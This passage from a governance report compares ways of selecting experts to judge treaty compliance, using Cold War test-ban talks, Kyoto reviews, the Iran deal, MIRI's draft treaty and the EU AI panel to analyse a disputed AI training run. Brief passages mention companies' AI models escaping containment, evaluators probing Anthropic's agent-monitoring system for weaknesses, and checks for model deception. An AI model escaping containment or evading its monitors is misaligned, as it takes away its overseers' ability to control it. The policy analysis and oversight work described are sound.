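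The 1958 talks were an easier test than A's case would be, for two reasons. The scientists were designing a monitoring system, so nobody was accused of anything. They also had very little evidence to disagree about, with seismic records of only one underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier.

### The same delegations, a year later

In October 1958 the United States finished a series of tests that included seven underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic records. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, American officials agreed that they had to reopen the question because of the new data. The Soviets refused for months, then sent their scientists back to Geneva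 in November 1959 for what became Technical Working Group 2. Fedorov and his American counterpart, James Fisk, again led their delegations.

The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, has reconstructed the meetings from the verbatim records. The delegations arrived with incompatible instructions. The Americans were to update the 1958 estimates in the light of the new data, and the Soviets were to leave those estimates alone. They then disagreed about nearly everything that followed, including how large a tremor an explosion makes. If Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons and M the seismic magnitude, the two sides fitted the measurements as follows (the logarithm is to base 10):

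United States: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet lines cross at about 45 kilotons and move apart as explosions get smaller. For one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a test with a lower magnitude could be mistaken for many more natural tremors. The 1958 report had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviets said 7,400 and, in their final report, 3,000.

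Much of the gap came from decisions about which readings to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two stations in southern California whose readings were much lower than the rest. He also left out every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered magnitudes unreliable. The Americans kept all the readings. For one 22-kiloton test, his method gave an average magnitude of 5.1 and theirs gave 4.8. The American statistician John Tukey told Riznichenko that almost anyone in the profession would find his method very peculiar. Experts on A's training run would face similar choices. An engineer could defend leaving out the hours when A's power meter seemed faulty, and doing so might move the estimate of utilisation across the 43 percent line.

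Scientists often disagree about outliers, but Barth finds that in Geneva each scientist's position matched his nationality completely. No Soviet delegate would defend the American seismograph, and no American would criticise it. The Americans presented a theory that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion's signal by a factor of up to 300. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who wanted one, both argued for the American theory.

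He finds no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. But the physicist Harold Brown, a US delegate, reported in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, a secret message to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that the Soviets had accepted the muffling effect in private and denied it in formal sessions. Brown's word is not enough, because he was using the failure of the talks to argue that the United States should resume testing. Still, a private remark would not appear in the verbatim record, and if he was right, the Soviet scientists were following instructions and might have conceded the point if they had been free to. Brown also wrote that the British, who badly wanted an agreed report, largely shared the Americans' technical views. That suggests the American reading did not merely reflect American policy, though this claim also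 comes from an American.

The talks also exposed a drawback of having a government's own experts sign a finding. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding legal document and dismissed the new measurements as "views". The Soviet government stood by the finding its experts had signed, even after better data had arrived, while the United States, which had signed the same report, wanted to revise it within months. If A's and B's delegates agreed on a method for estimating utilisation, they would also need a rule for when new evidence allows either state to reopen it.

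Technical Working Group 2 ended in open disagreement, and the scientists returned the problem to the diplomats. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not jointly measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites until 1988.

### A committee that has never met

A committee with a neutral chair might keep national delegations from forming two fixed blocs. The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, provides for such a committee. The treaty prohibits hostile uses of techniques that manipulate natural processes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It followed the American programme of seeding clouds over Vietnam and Laos to lengthen the monsoon and flood supply routes.

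Under Article V, any party can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, and the Secretary-General must do so within one month. Any party may then appoint an expert. The Secretary-General or a representative chairs the committee, and each expert can request information from states and international organisations through the chair. The experts may vote on procedure if they cannot reach consensus, but the treaty's annex forbids voting on substance. The committee sends the Secretary-General a summary of its findings of fact, which must include all the views and information the experts presented. The Secretary-General then sends the summary to every party.

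The ban on voting protects a state with few allies. If forty of B's allies each appointed an engineer, those engineers could not outvote A's engineer and declare that utilisation had been 45 percent. The summary would have to include A's figure and the reasons for it. But if the experts split as they did in 1959, the compliance body would receive two national positions and no finding. The convention does not require experts to act independently of the governments that appoint them, so such a split seems quite likely.

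No one can check this against experience, because the committee "has never been activated" (Vöneky, 2020, *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*). The parties came closest at their 1992 review conference, where they disagreed about what the convention covered. According to a United Nations summary record of 18 September that year, Canada's delegation said that it and others had tried to get the conference to convene the committee. The delegation doubted that the convention could be called effective while these questions of interpretation remained open.

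In more than forty years, no state has made a formal accusation for the committee to examine, so the lack of cases is little evidence of whether the design works. But it does suggest that a right to convene experts within a month is of little use if states are not in the habit of exercising it. The parties have not kept up their general meetings either. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* that the convention has 78 parties and that fewer than ten of them answered yes when the Secretary-General asked whether to hold a third review conference.

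States may also be reluctant to ask for an inquiry because the committee, as Vöneky explains, can find facts but cannot decide that a state broke the convention. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all parties to the convention, can veto action against themselves. B would have little reason to spend months on a technical finding about A's training run if A could then block any decision based on it.

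### Kyoto's list of nominees

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries, produced a working system of party nomination. Each country with a limit filed an annual emissions inventory, and a team of experts reviewed every one without waiting for an accusation.

Governments nominated most of the Kyoto Protocol's expert reviewers but did not choose who served on each team. Under the UN climate convention's *Guidelines for review under Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol*, the convention's secretariat selects each team from a list of nominees for the right mix of skills and a balance between developed and developing countries. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Experts may not review their own country or any country that nominated or funds them, and the same team may not review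 a country two years in a row. The experts serve in a personal capacity, must pass an assessment of their competence, and must refrain from political judgements. But reviewers from developed countries usually depend on their own governments to pay for their participation.

A review gives the country several chances to correct problems before anyone accuses it of a breach. The team asks questions and advises on how to fix the problems it finds. The country can correct its figures, supply more information and comment on a draft of the report. If part of the inventory still falls short of the agreed methods, the team calculates an "adjustment", its own estimate to replace the country's figure. Under the Protocol's technical guidance, adjustments should be conservative, so estimates of emissions subject to a limit should err on the high side.

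This rule would be useful for training runs. If A could not produce logs to support its figure of 35 percent utilisation, a review team might substitute 42 percent. That would put A's run at about 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit, and give A a strong reason to keep better logs next time. But if the team chose 44 percent, the total would rise to about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, and a cautious assumption would have put A in breach. Kyoto's negotiators foresaw this difficulty, so when a country disputes an adjustment, the Enforcement Branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee (the compliance body, in this report's terms) decides whether to apply it.

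The Enforcement Branch also hears cases about broken obligations. A review team can start one by listing a "question of implementation" in its report, but only if the problem concerns a mandatory requirement and the country has failed to fix it in the time allowed. Under the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022), the committee's officers have seven days to send the question to the right branch. A party can also raise a question about another party if it supplies corroborating information. The committee's members are elected by the parties but swear an oath of impartiality and must stand aside if they have a conflict of interest.

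The Enforcement Branch made its first finding of non-compliance in April 2008, against Greece. A review team had questioned whether the country still had the institutions and trained staff to produce a reliable inventory, after responsibility for the work changed hands. Greece replied that it had since reorganised. The branch took additional expert advice before ruling against Greece and suspending it from international emissions trading. It restored Greece's eligibility that November.

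The extra advice shows that a good review report may not be enough for the deciding body. A report describes the facts as the team found them, and by the hearing the country may have changed its system or thought of new arguments. The committee's rules allow a branch to consult experts, but it must first define the question, identify the experts and set a procedure. A country can also bring its own expert witnesses to a hearing. In A's case, this would let the engineer who ran the cluster explain the logs in person without helping to decide the finding.

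Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, concludes that the design of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance system only partly kept politics out during the first period of binding limits, from 2008 to 2012. The Compliance Committee had a separate Facilitative Branch to help countries comply, but in practice the expert review teams took over much of this work and dealt with countries informally. Small groups of technical experts ended up practising diplomacy, which in her view raises doubts about whether they treated countries reliably and consistently. She would limit the teams to technical and procedural tasks, or add procedural safeguards that fit the political role they have acquired.

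The politics she describes came mainly from the teams' tasks, and choosing the members differently might not have removed it. The guidelines required the same people to advise a country on fixing a problem and to report the problem if it remained unfixed. That gave a team some room to decide, in conversation with the government concerned, whether a problem reached the committee. An independent panel with the same two tasks would have faced the same temptation. For training runs, the people who help A correct its declaration should probably not also decide whether to refer A to the compliance body, and B should at least learn of the correction.

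By the time Huggins wrote, the Enforcement Branch had decided eight substantive matters, concerning Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia. So experts drawn from a list of party nominees can supply findings to a compliance body that acts on them. But the system could not keep Canada, a large emitter, in the treaty. Canada was on course to miss its emissions target and announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Huggins notes heavy criticism of the compliance system for not dealing with this. The reviewers' independence had little to do with the failure, since nobody seriously disputed Canada's numbers.

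### How much control a government keeps

Party nominees are usually criticized as advocates with technical qualifications. Technical Working Group 2 supports this criticism for delegates, and experiments support it for experts hired by one side. But how far it applies to other nominees depends largely on how much control a government has over them. In Geneva, each government chose its delegates for that particular dispute, instructed them and received their reports. Under the Kyoto rules, Greece could nominate people to the list of experts but could not put any of them on the team that reviewed Greece.

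Governments still have some influence over a list because they can nominate loyal officials, and a competence test does not measure loyalty. A reviewer whose ministry pays for the trip and decides on promotions may hesitate to embarrass an ally. The secretariat can reduce this risk by mixing nationalities within each team and rejecting nominees whose ties to the case are too close. For AI, the ban on nationals and nominees of the reviewed state would also need to cover reviewers' employers. Otherwise, a Canadian engineer employed by A's largest developer could review that developer's training run.

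A list of nominated experts also needs a fair number of parties to work. If forty states each nominated five engineers, the secretariat would have 200 names. In a case involving states A and B, it could exclude both states' nominees and still choose from 190, although many of those might never have worked on a cluster of 30,000 chips. If A and B were the only parties, excluding both sets of nominees would leave nobody, and excluding only A's would leave the case to B's engineers. Two rivals who wanted this design would have to let other states supply the experts or bring those states into the agreement.

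Having a neutral selector choose the experts removes several of the reasons for wanting party nominees. Engineers from third countries would not hold A's security clearances or know its systems, and A's government could reject their finding without disowning an expert of its own. The remaining reasons are that A helped write the rules and fill the list, and that its nominees review other states under the same terms. For greenhouse gases, this was enough to get foreign reviewers access to national statistics, including confidential data that they had to keep secret even after their service ended. The records of a cluster that also does military work are far more sensitive, and a state might not give a foreign government's nominee access on a promise of confidentiality.

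## Mixed and standing bodies

A state may distrust both independent experts and its rival's experts, and neither an ad hoc panel nor party nomination resolves both objections. The two designs differ mainly in who picks the experts, but a state would probably care just as much about who can stop an inspection, what the experts can see and who makes the final ruling. A treaty can allocate these powers separately, so states are not limited to these two designs. One state might let an outsider choose the experts if it could keep them out of one building, and its rival might accept that state's engineers as experts if an outsider had the casting vote.

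Four existing or proposed bodies divide the powers differently. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal provided for an Advisory Board of both sides' appointees and an independent member. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would put a technical body under the joint control of the United States and China. The EU has a standing Scientific Panel. Some AI companies have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices.

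| | Who nominates | Who can block | What the experts can see | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal's Advisory Board | Each side of the dispute appoints one member; the deal names nobody to pick the independent third | Either side, by refusing to agree on the third member | Whatever the parties hand over | The complaining state |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China jointly appoint the head; states supply many of the inspectors and representatives | The United States or China | Code, data and chips at declared sites; suspected sites only if both agree | The two states together, or each for itself if they disagree |
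| EU Scientific Panel | Experts apply, and the European Commission selects them within national quotas | The Commission's AI Office, which can refuse a request for information | Mainly what the Commission obtains from developers | The Commission |
| Embedded assessments | So far, the developer invites the evaluators | The developer | Systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would | The developer |

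### One member each and a third from outside

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out inspections. Complaints went to a Joint Commission of all eight participants. It normally decided by consensus, so an accused state could block a finding against itself.

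The Advisory Board partly solved this problem. Once the Joint Commission had considered a complaint, either the accuser or the accused could ask the board for an opinion. Each would appoint one of the board's three members, and the third would be independent. The Joint Commission had to consider the board's opinion but did not have to follow it.

A board like this would have advantages in judging A's training run. A's appointee might argue for 35 percent utilisation and B's for 45, and each would notice mistakes that hurt the side that appointed them. The third member would hear the best case for both figures before choosing. But if the vote went two to one, the opinion would in effect be the third member's, and the Iran deal gives little detail on how to select that member. It had no fallback like the World Bank's role under the Indus treaty, so a state that wanted no opinion could have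 blocked one by rejecting every candidate.

The board also had no right to enter a site or demand records, because the deal handled access separately. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on how to resolve the agency's concerns about an undeclared site, five of the eight members of the Joint Commission could decide what Iran had to do. Iran, China and Russia together could not have blocked such a decision. For a dispute about a training run, a majority rule of this kind might be more useful than a well-balanced board, because the board can't estimate utilisation from logs it hasn't received.

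Whatever the board concluded, a complaining state that remained dissatisfied and considered the breach significant could stop carrying out its own commitments and notify the UN Security Council. The Council would then vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and the old sanctions would return unless it passed. A permanent member with a complaint could therefore restore the sanctions alone by vetoing the resolution, even if all three board members had sided with Iran.

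The Advisory Board appears never to have met. The United States left the deal in May 2018 over its terms, while the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the nuclear limits, so technical experts had little to decide. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the dispute to the board. In August 2025 they notified the Security Council, and the UN sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China called this invalid, partly because they thought the three countries had not followed the dispute procedure properly.

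This is weak evidence about how well a mixed board reasons, but it suggests that states which can act alone will not make much effort to obtain a non-binding opinion. A treaty between A and B could require B to obtain the board's opinion before suspending its own obligations. B could still ignore the opinion, but a neutral estimate of A's utilisation would be on the record.

### A technical body under two vetoes

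MIRI expects that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty that MIRI's governance team would like. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A's disputed run would be far over the limit on either side's figures.

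A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor how their owners use them, test models and propose changes to the technical rules. It would combine an inspectorate with an expert advisory body. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would be the compliance body. The two countries would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years and could recall them. The Council could take positive decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

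Who supplies the experts depends on the task. Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP could start, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The developer would have to show the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list and could not take data away.

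Approval in advance shifts the burden of proof. B would not have to show afterwards that A had exceeded a limit, because A could not begin until B's inspector was satisfied. But Article IV of the draft, which covers training, does not require an inspector to give reasons for refusing, so an American inspector could hold up a Chinese company's harmless medical model for commercial advantage. China could retaliate against an American model, and that threat might restrain both countries.

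For suspected secret sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections by a team approved by both the inspected and requesting states. The technical body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which should prevent some disputes during a crisis. This process resembles the WTO's search for hormone experts, except that either side could veto a candidate. If both sides had used vetoes in the hormone case, at most one candidate would have remained.

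Limits on research are the most openly political part of the system. Each member state would send a representative to a Research Controls division, which would decide which AI research to prohibit, which to allow under supervision, and when to change those limits. The representatives would need the expertise to judge whether a new training method could cut the computation needed for a dangerous model, and they would also decide how much useful research to give up, which is a matter for governments. The Geneva delegates had a similar dual role in 1958. Article VIII gives no voting rule for the division, though the vetoes of the United States and China would still apply to changes in its rules.

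Suppose that A and B are the two members of the Council, and that B's satellites have found what looks like an undeclared data centre in A. B could raise its concern, and A would have to answer within days. If the answer did not satisfy B, the Council could ask the technical body to compile documents and hold closed technical sessions where specialists could discuss sensitive evidence. But the Council acts by consensus, so A could block that request, and then the challenge inspection, a finding that it had broken the treaty, and any penalty. The articles on the Council, inspections and disputes contain no rule that makes an accused member stand aside.

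Such a rule would be of little use anyway with only two members, since B would be left to judge its own complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections, solves this problem with a larger council, in which neither the accuser nor the accused votes on the inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it, whereas under MIRI's draft it happens only if everyone agrees. The draft allows more states to join its Council, but under the consensus rule each new member would bring another veto.

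B would still have options in a deadlock. The technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, and each would use its intelligence services for its own verification. B's inspectors could also refuse to approve any more of A's declared runs.

The draft also allows a state with "credible evidence" of a serious violation to take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission. These may include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review such an action afterwards, but B could block a finding that it had gone too far, just as A had blocked the original finding, and the two states would have no agreed account of the facts.

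MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". The Council can't be neutral in a dispute between the United States and China, which is the dispute that matters most, but it might be in a complaint between two smaller states if neither the United States nor China wanted to protect one of them.

Scher and colleagues include the vetoes because they think that no agreement would be viable without both countries, and that each would insist on assurance from its own analysis. Bilateral arms control has worked without a neutral judge before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 left the United States and the Soviet Union to judge each other's compliance, and they destroyed their ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges. The treaty ended in 2019, after years in which the United States accused Russia of fielding a banned missile, Russia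 denied it, and no third party could rule on the evidence.

The two states could keep their vetoes over penalties but give up the veto over technical inquiries. The draft already lets the Director-General alone tighten a FLOP threshold for thirty days when inaction would pose a security risk. If the Director-General had a similar power to open an inquiry and call the closed technical sessions, the specialists could reach a technical finding even when the Council was split. State A could then still block penalties, but it could not stop the specialists from comparing its electricity records with its declaration.

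### Sixty experts in Brussels

The EU's Scientific Panel is already at work, and its subjects include the size of training runs. A developer might claim to have used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the panel suspected that the true figure was above the threshold, it could formally alert the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

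According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Candidates had applied through an open call the previous year. At least 80 percent of members must come from countries in the EU and the associated European Free Trade Association. The rules provide for at least one expert from each of these countries and no more than three from any country. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests.

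The quotas came from the member states, which had to approve the panel's detailed rules and used this power to press for national places, according to Zenner (2025) in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone who understood the most advanced models. He wanted specialists who had tested such models from outside the companies, and younger people who worked on them every day.

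The Commission seems to have found at least some of them. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR among the members. It is hard to tell from the list whether the quotas kept out better candidates.

A quota also gives a country much less control than nomination does. Malta can expect a Maltese expert on the panel, but it can't tell that person what to write. A treaty between countries A and B might copy this by having a neutral official choose the members, including at least one from each country who knows its industry. Those members' independence would depend partly on where they lived. An engineer with a family and a career in A might hesitate to accuse A's government, even without formal instructions.

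The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". A simple majority can issue one, which would take 31 votes if all 60 members took part. The alert must identify the developer, state the relevant facts, and explain why the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes, but does not oblige it to do so.

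A smaller group, one third of the members (20 on a full panel), can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office may refuse. The low threshold lets a minority pursue a well-founded suspicion, which is useful on technical questions because a few specialists may see a problem before the other members do. The panel also appoints rapporteurs for particular tasks, so not all sixty members have to read the same logs. Individual members may help evaluate models.

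There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by December 2026, though it may have issued one confidentially. It has contributed to enforcement less formally. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after a special meeting on 9 October, members supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the case had affected the EU and what the company had changed since. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations and several kinds of risk.

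So the panel has helped decide what to ask companies, but the companies supply the answers, and the panel has yet to show publicly that it can establish a disputed fact. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and evaluation results. Without that capacity, the panel could challenge a developer's FLOP count but might have no better figure to offer.

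Its membership could create the same kind of conflict as in the hormones case. If the AI Office asked the panel to assess the summer's investigation at OpenAI, Wijk would be judging his own work. With 59 other members, the panel could easily leave him out of that task and question him as a witness. A large standing body can exclude members in this way more often than a panel of three can, if someone checks for conflicts case by case.

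The arrangement would be harder to copy between A and B, because neither would accept the other in the Commission's role. They would need to create a body above them both, or accept that an alert from the experts would start a discussion in a council where each had a veto.

### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can let outside experts work in its building before anyone makes an accusation. American regulators do something similar in other industries. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, which Scher and colleagues cite in support of their own monitoring rules. In AI, people call the practice an embedded assessment if the outsiders get much the same access as employees.

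In the first known case, a single METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count METR and Redwood's visit to OpenAI that summer as the second case. Each case covered a narrow part of the company's activities.

Since then the companies have promised more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly committed the company to a continuing arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. These statements are useful, but they don't give evaluators a right of access.

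Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller design in which evaluators would examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models show signs of deception or other unwanted behaviour throughout their development. The evaluators would work continuously, because a review every year or two could miss several generations of models. A serious incident would prompt a separate investigation. At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet dealt with.

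A senior employee would have to respond to the findings. If that failed, the evaluators would take serious concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish a plan for implementing the recommendations it intended to adopt. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to go to government bodies eventually, but the version they recommend for now leaves final decisions within the company.

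None of this directly concerns the size of a training run, though the paper suggests that assessors could one day check commitments about the pace of AI development. They would be well placed to do so, because an assessor who had been in A's data centre for the 90 days of its run could have recorded utilisation as it happened and asked about a six-hour gap in the logs the same afternoon. A panel that arrived months later would have to reconstruct the utilisation and the reason for the gap from records that A holds.

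The access that makes embedding useful also makes it risky for the host, because assessors may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, keeping them physically away from unrelated operations, limiting what they take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they take certain other jobs. These measures might satisfy a company, but probably not a government with military work on the same cluster.

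After a year in A's offices, an assessor may have friends there and may accept A's explanations out of habit. Rotation, which the Kyoto rules required, would help. But an assessor who had approved A's method of counting FLOP in March could hardly judge B's challenge to it in September.

For that reason, embedded assessors seem better suited to serve as an inspectorate than as an expert advisory body. They could preserve the records and testify about what they saw, and a separate panel could make the technical finding. MIRI's draft includes a more adversarial version, in which the United States and China might each place auditors in selected high-risk organisations. Those auditors would find it easier to stay independent of their hosts, but much harder to get into the meetings where people speak freely.

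### Who can end the mandate

The UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts in 2009 to help monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The Secretary-General appointed the members, eight of them in later years, after consulting a committee of the Council. In practice each permanent member had a national on the panel, so it combined formal independence with something close to party nomination. The panel gathered evidence from governments and reported on suspected violations, and the committee and the Council decided how to respond.

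The Council had to vote to renew the panel's mandate about once a year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, and China abstained. Russia argued that the panel had lost its objectivity and that the Council should set an end date for the sanctions. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. In April, shortly before the mandate ran out, some of the panel's members examined missile debris in Kharkiv and concluded that it came from a North Korean missile.

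The sanctions stayed in force because repealing them would have required a vote that the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto. The panel, however, would end unless the Council renewed it, so Russia could remove the experts while the sanctions continued. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. The team can collect evidence, but it has no mandate from the Council, and neither Russia nor China takes part.

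Each of the other bodies also depends on someone who could obstruct its work. A company can ask its embedded assessors to leave. The European Commission can't abolish the Scientific Panel on its own, since the AI Act established it, but it can turn down the panel's requests and will choose its members again when their terms expire in 2028. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to agree on the technical body's budget, so either could cut off its funding without formally closing it. If they could not agree on a new Director-General, the post might stay empty.

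Under the Iran deal, a veto restored sanctions instead of blocking them. A treaty on training runs could protect its experts in the same way. Their mandate and the previous year's budget would continue until the council agreed to end them, so A's veto could not shut the body down. A could still refuse the experts entry or withdraw from the treaty, but it could not get rid of them and remain a member in good standing.

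## Whether the choice of experts changes who believes them

If experts find that A's utilisation was 46 percent, A's government has to decide whether to accept or dispute the figure, and B and the other parties have to decide whether to act on it. Scientists outside the process, who know enough to check the work, will tell journalists and legislators whether it was sound. The same experts may not convince all of these audiences, because A would trust its own engineer more than a stranger, while the engineer's tie to A would make B more doubtful.

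Experts are actually biased if their finding moves towards the side that chose them, and perceived as biased if readers expect such a shift, even when there is none. Readers may suspect a scrupulous nominee of bias that does not exist. They may also miss actual bias in a panel with a spotless reputation, for instance if its members all learned the same faulty method.

Perceived bias does more damage to some findings than to others. Suppose an official in a third country thinks it equally likely that A kept or broke the limit. She expects an independent panel to be right 80 percent of the time. She expects A's own nominee to clear A 90 percent of the time if A is innocent, and 60 percent of the time if A is guilty. If the panel clears A, her confidence that A kept the limit rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the nominee clears A, it rises only to

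0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

But if the nominee finds against A, her confidence that A broke the limit rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 percent,

which is as much as the panel could have achieved. A nominee's word is therefore weak when it suits the nominating government and strong when it doesn't. The calculation uses only her expectations, so the nominee's real honesty makes no difference to it.

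### Experts who know who hired them

Some of the best evidence on actual bias comes from criminal justice. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts had reason to take the job seriously, since the researchers had offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day training workshop in return for paid consultation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

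Each expert scored four offenders on two instruments for judging the risk of reoffending. One relies largely on a fixed list of risk factors, while the other asks the clinician to rate psychopathic traits and leaves more room for judgement. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations (*d* = 0.85). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored offenders higher than about 80 percent of the defence experts did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the effect was much larger on the more subjective instrument.

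A shift of that size could matter in A's case. If competent engineers' estimates of utilisation had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a shift of 0.85 standard deviations would be about 2.5 points. One engineer might then report 42 percent and another, reading the same logs, 44.5 percent, which would put them on opposite sides of the 43 percent limit. Good logs should shrink the gap because they leave less room for judgement. The gap would probably grow if A had lost some of its logs and the engineers had to guess at the missing hours.

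The experiment is only a rough guide to how treaty experts would behave. The psychologists worked alone for one client, whereas experts from A and B would usually sit in the same room and question each other's choices. A reviewer drawn from a list to examine a third country has no client in the dispute. The pressure on delegates could be greater than in the experiment, though, because a government has far more power over its own scientists than a lawyer has over a consultant. The seismologists at Geneva in 1959 divided entirely by nationality. The experiment also measured only the experts' scores, not whether a judge or jury would have believed them.

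An expert's bias toward the side they work for may not show in their overall conclusion. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous summary of a child abuse case and a letter assigning each of them to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. Participants rated the credibility of the accusation from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. The groups did differ in the evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 (all of it favouring the defence) to +1 (all of it favouring the alleged victim), participants working for the defence scored on average 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

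That difference only just reached statistical significance, and Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants. The letters also argued each side's case, so participants may have been influenced more by what they read first than by having a client. Still, B should examine more than the number in a report on A's training run. Two engineers could agree on 42 percent while one built the explanation around a reassuring power record and mentioned a worrying gap in the logs only in an appendix. A compliance body with no engineers might rely heavily on that explanation.

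Random assignment makes the Murrie experiment convincing, but it leaves out the way experts and clients choose each other in real disputes. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Of these, 140 would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would refuse all three. None would work only for the prosecution, but 18 would work for the defence and not the prosecution, and this group was on average the most opposed to capital punishment.

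Selection of this kind would add to any bias from being hired. A government looking for an engineer to defend its declaration will tend to find one who already thinks the accusation is unfair or the limit is foolish. Selection also affects independent panels. The 42 psychologists who refused every client were more opposed to the death penalty than the 140 who accepted all of them, so a court choosing neutrally among willing experts would get a group more favourable to capital punishment than the profession as a whole. Engineers who consider training limits pointless might similarly decline to serve on a panel that enforces them, and A could fairly ask who had declined.

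### Review by governments and review by experts

The United Nations reviews countries' human rights records in two ways, which allows a comparison between experts and governments as reviewers. Each treaty body is a committee of independent experts that monitors one of the main human rights treaties. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments review one another. Both reviews start from the country's own report and end with recommendations that nobody can enforce.

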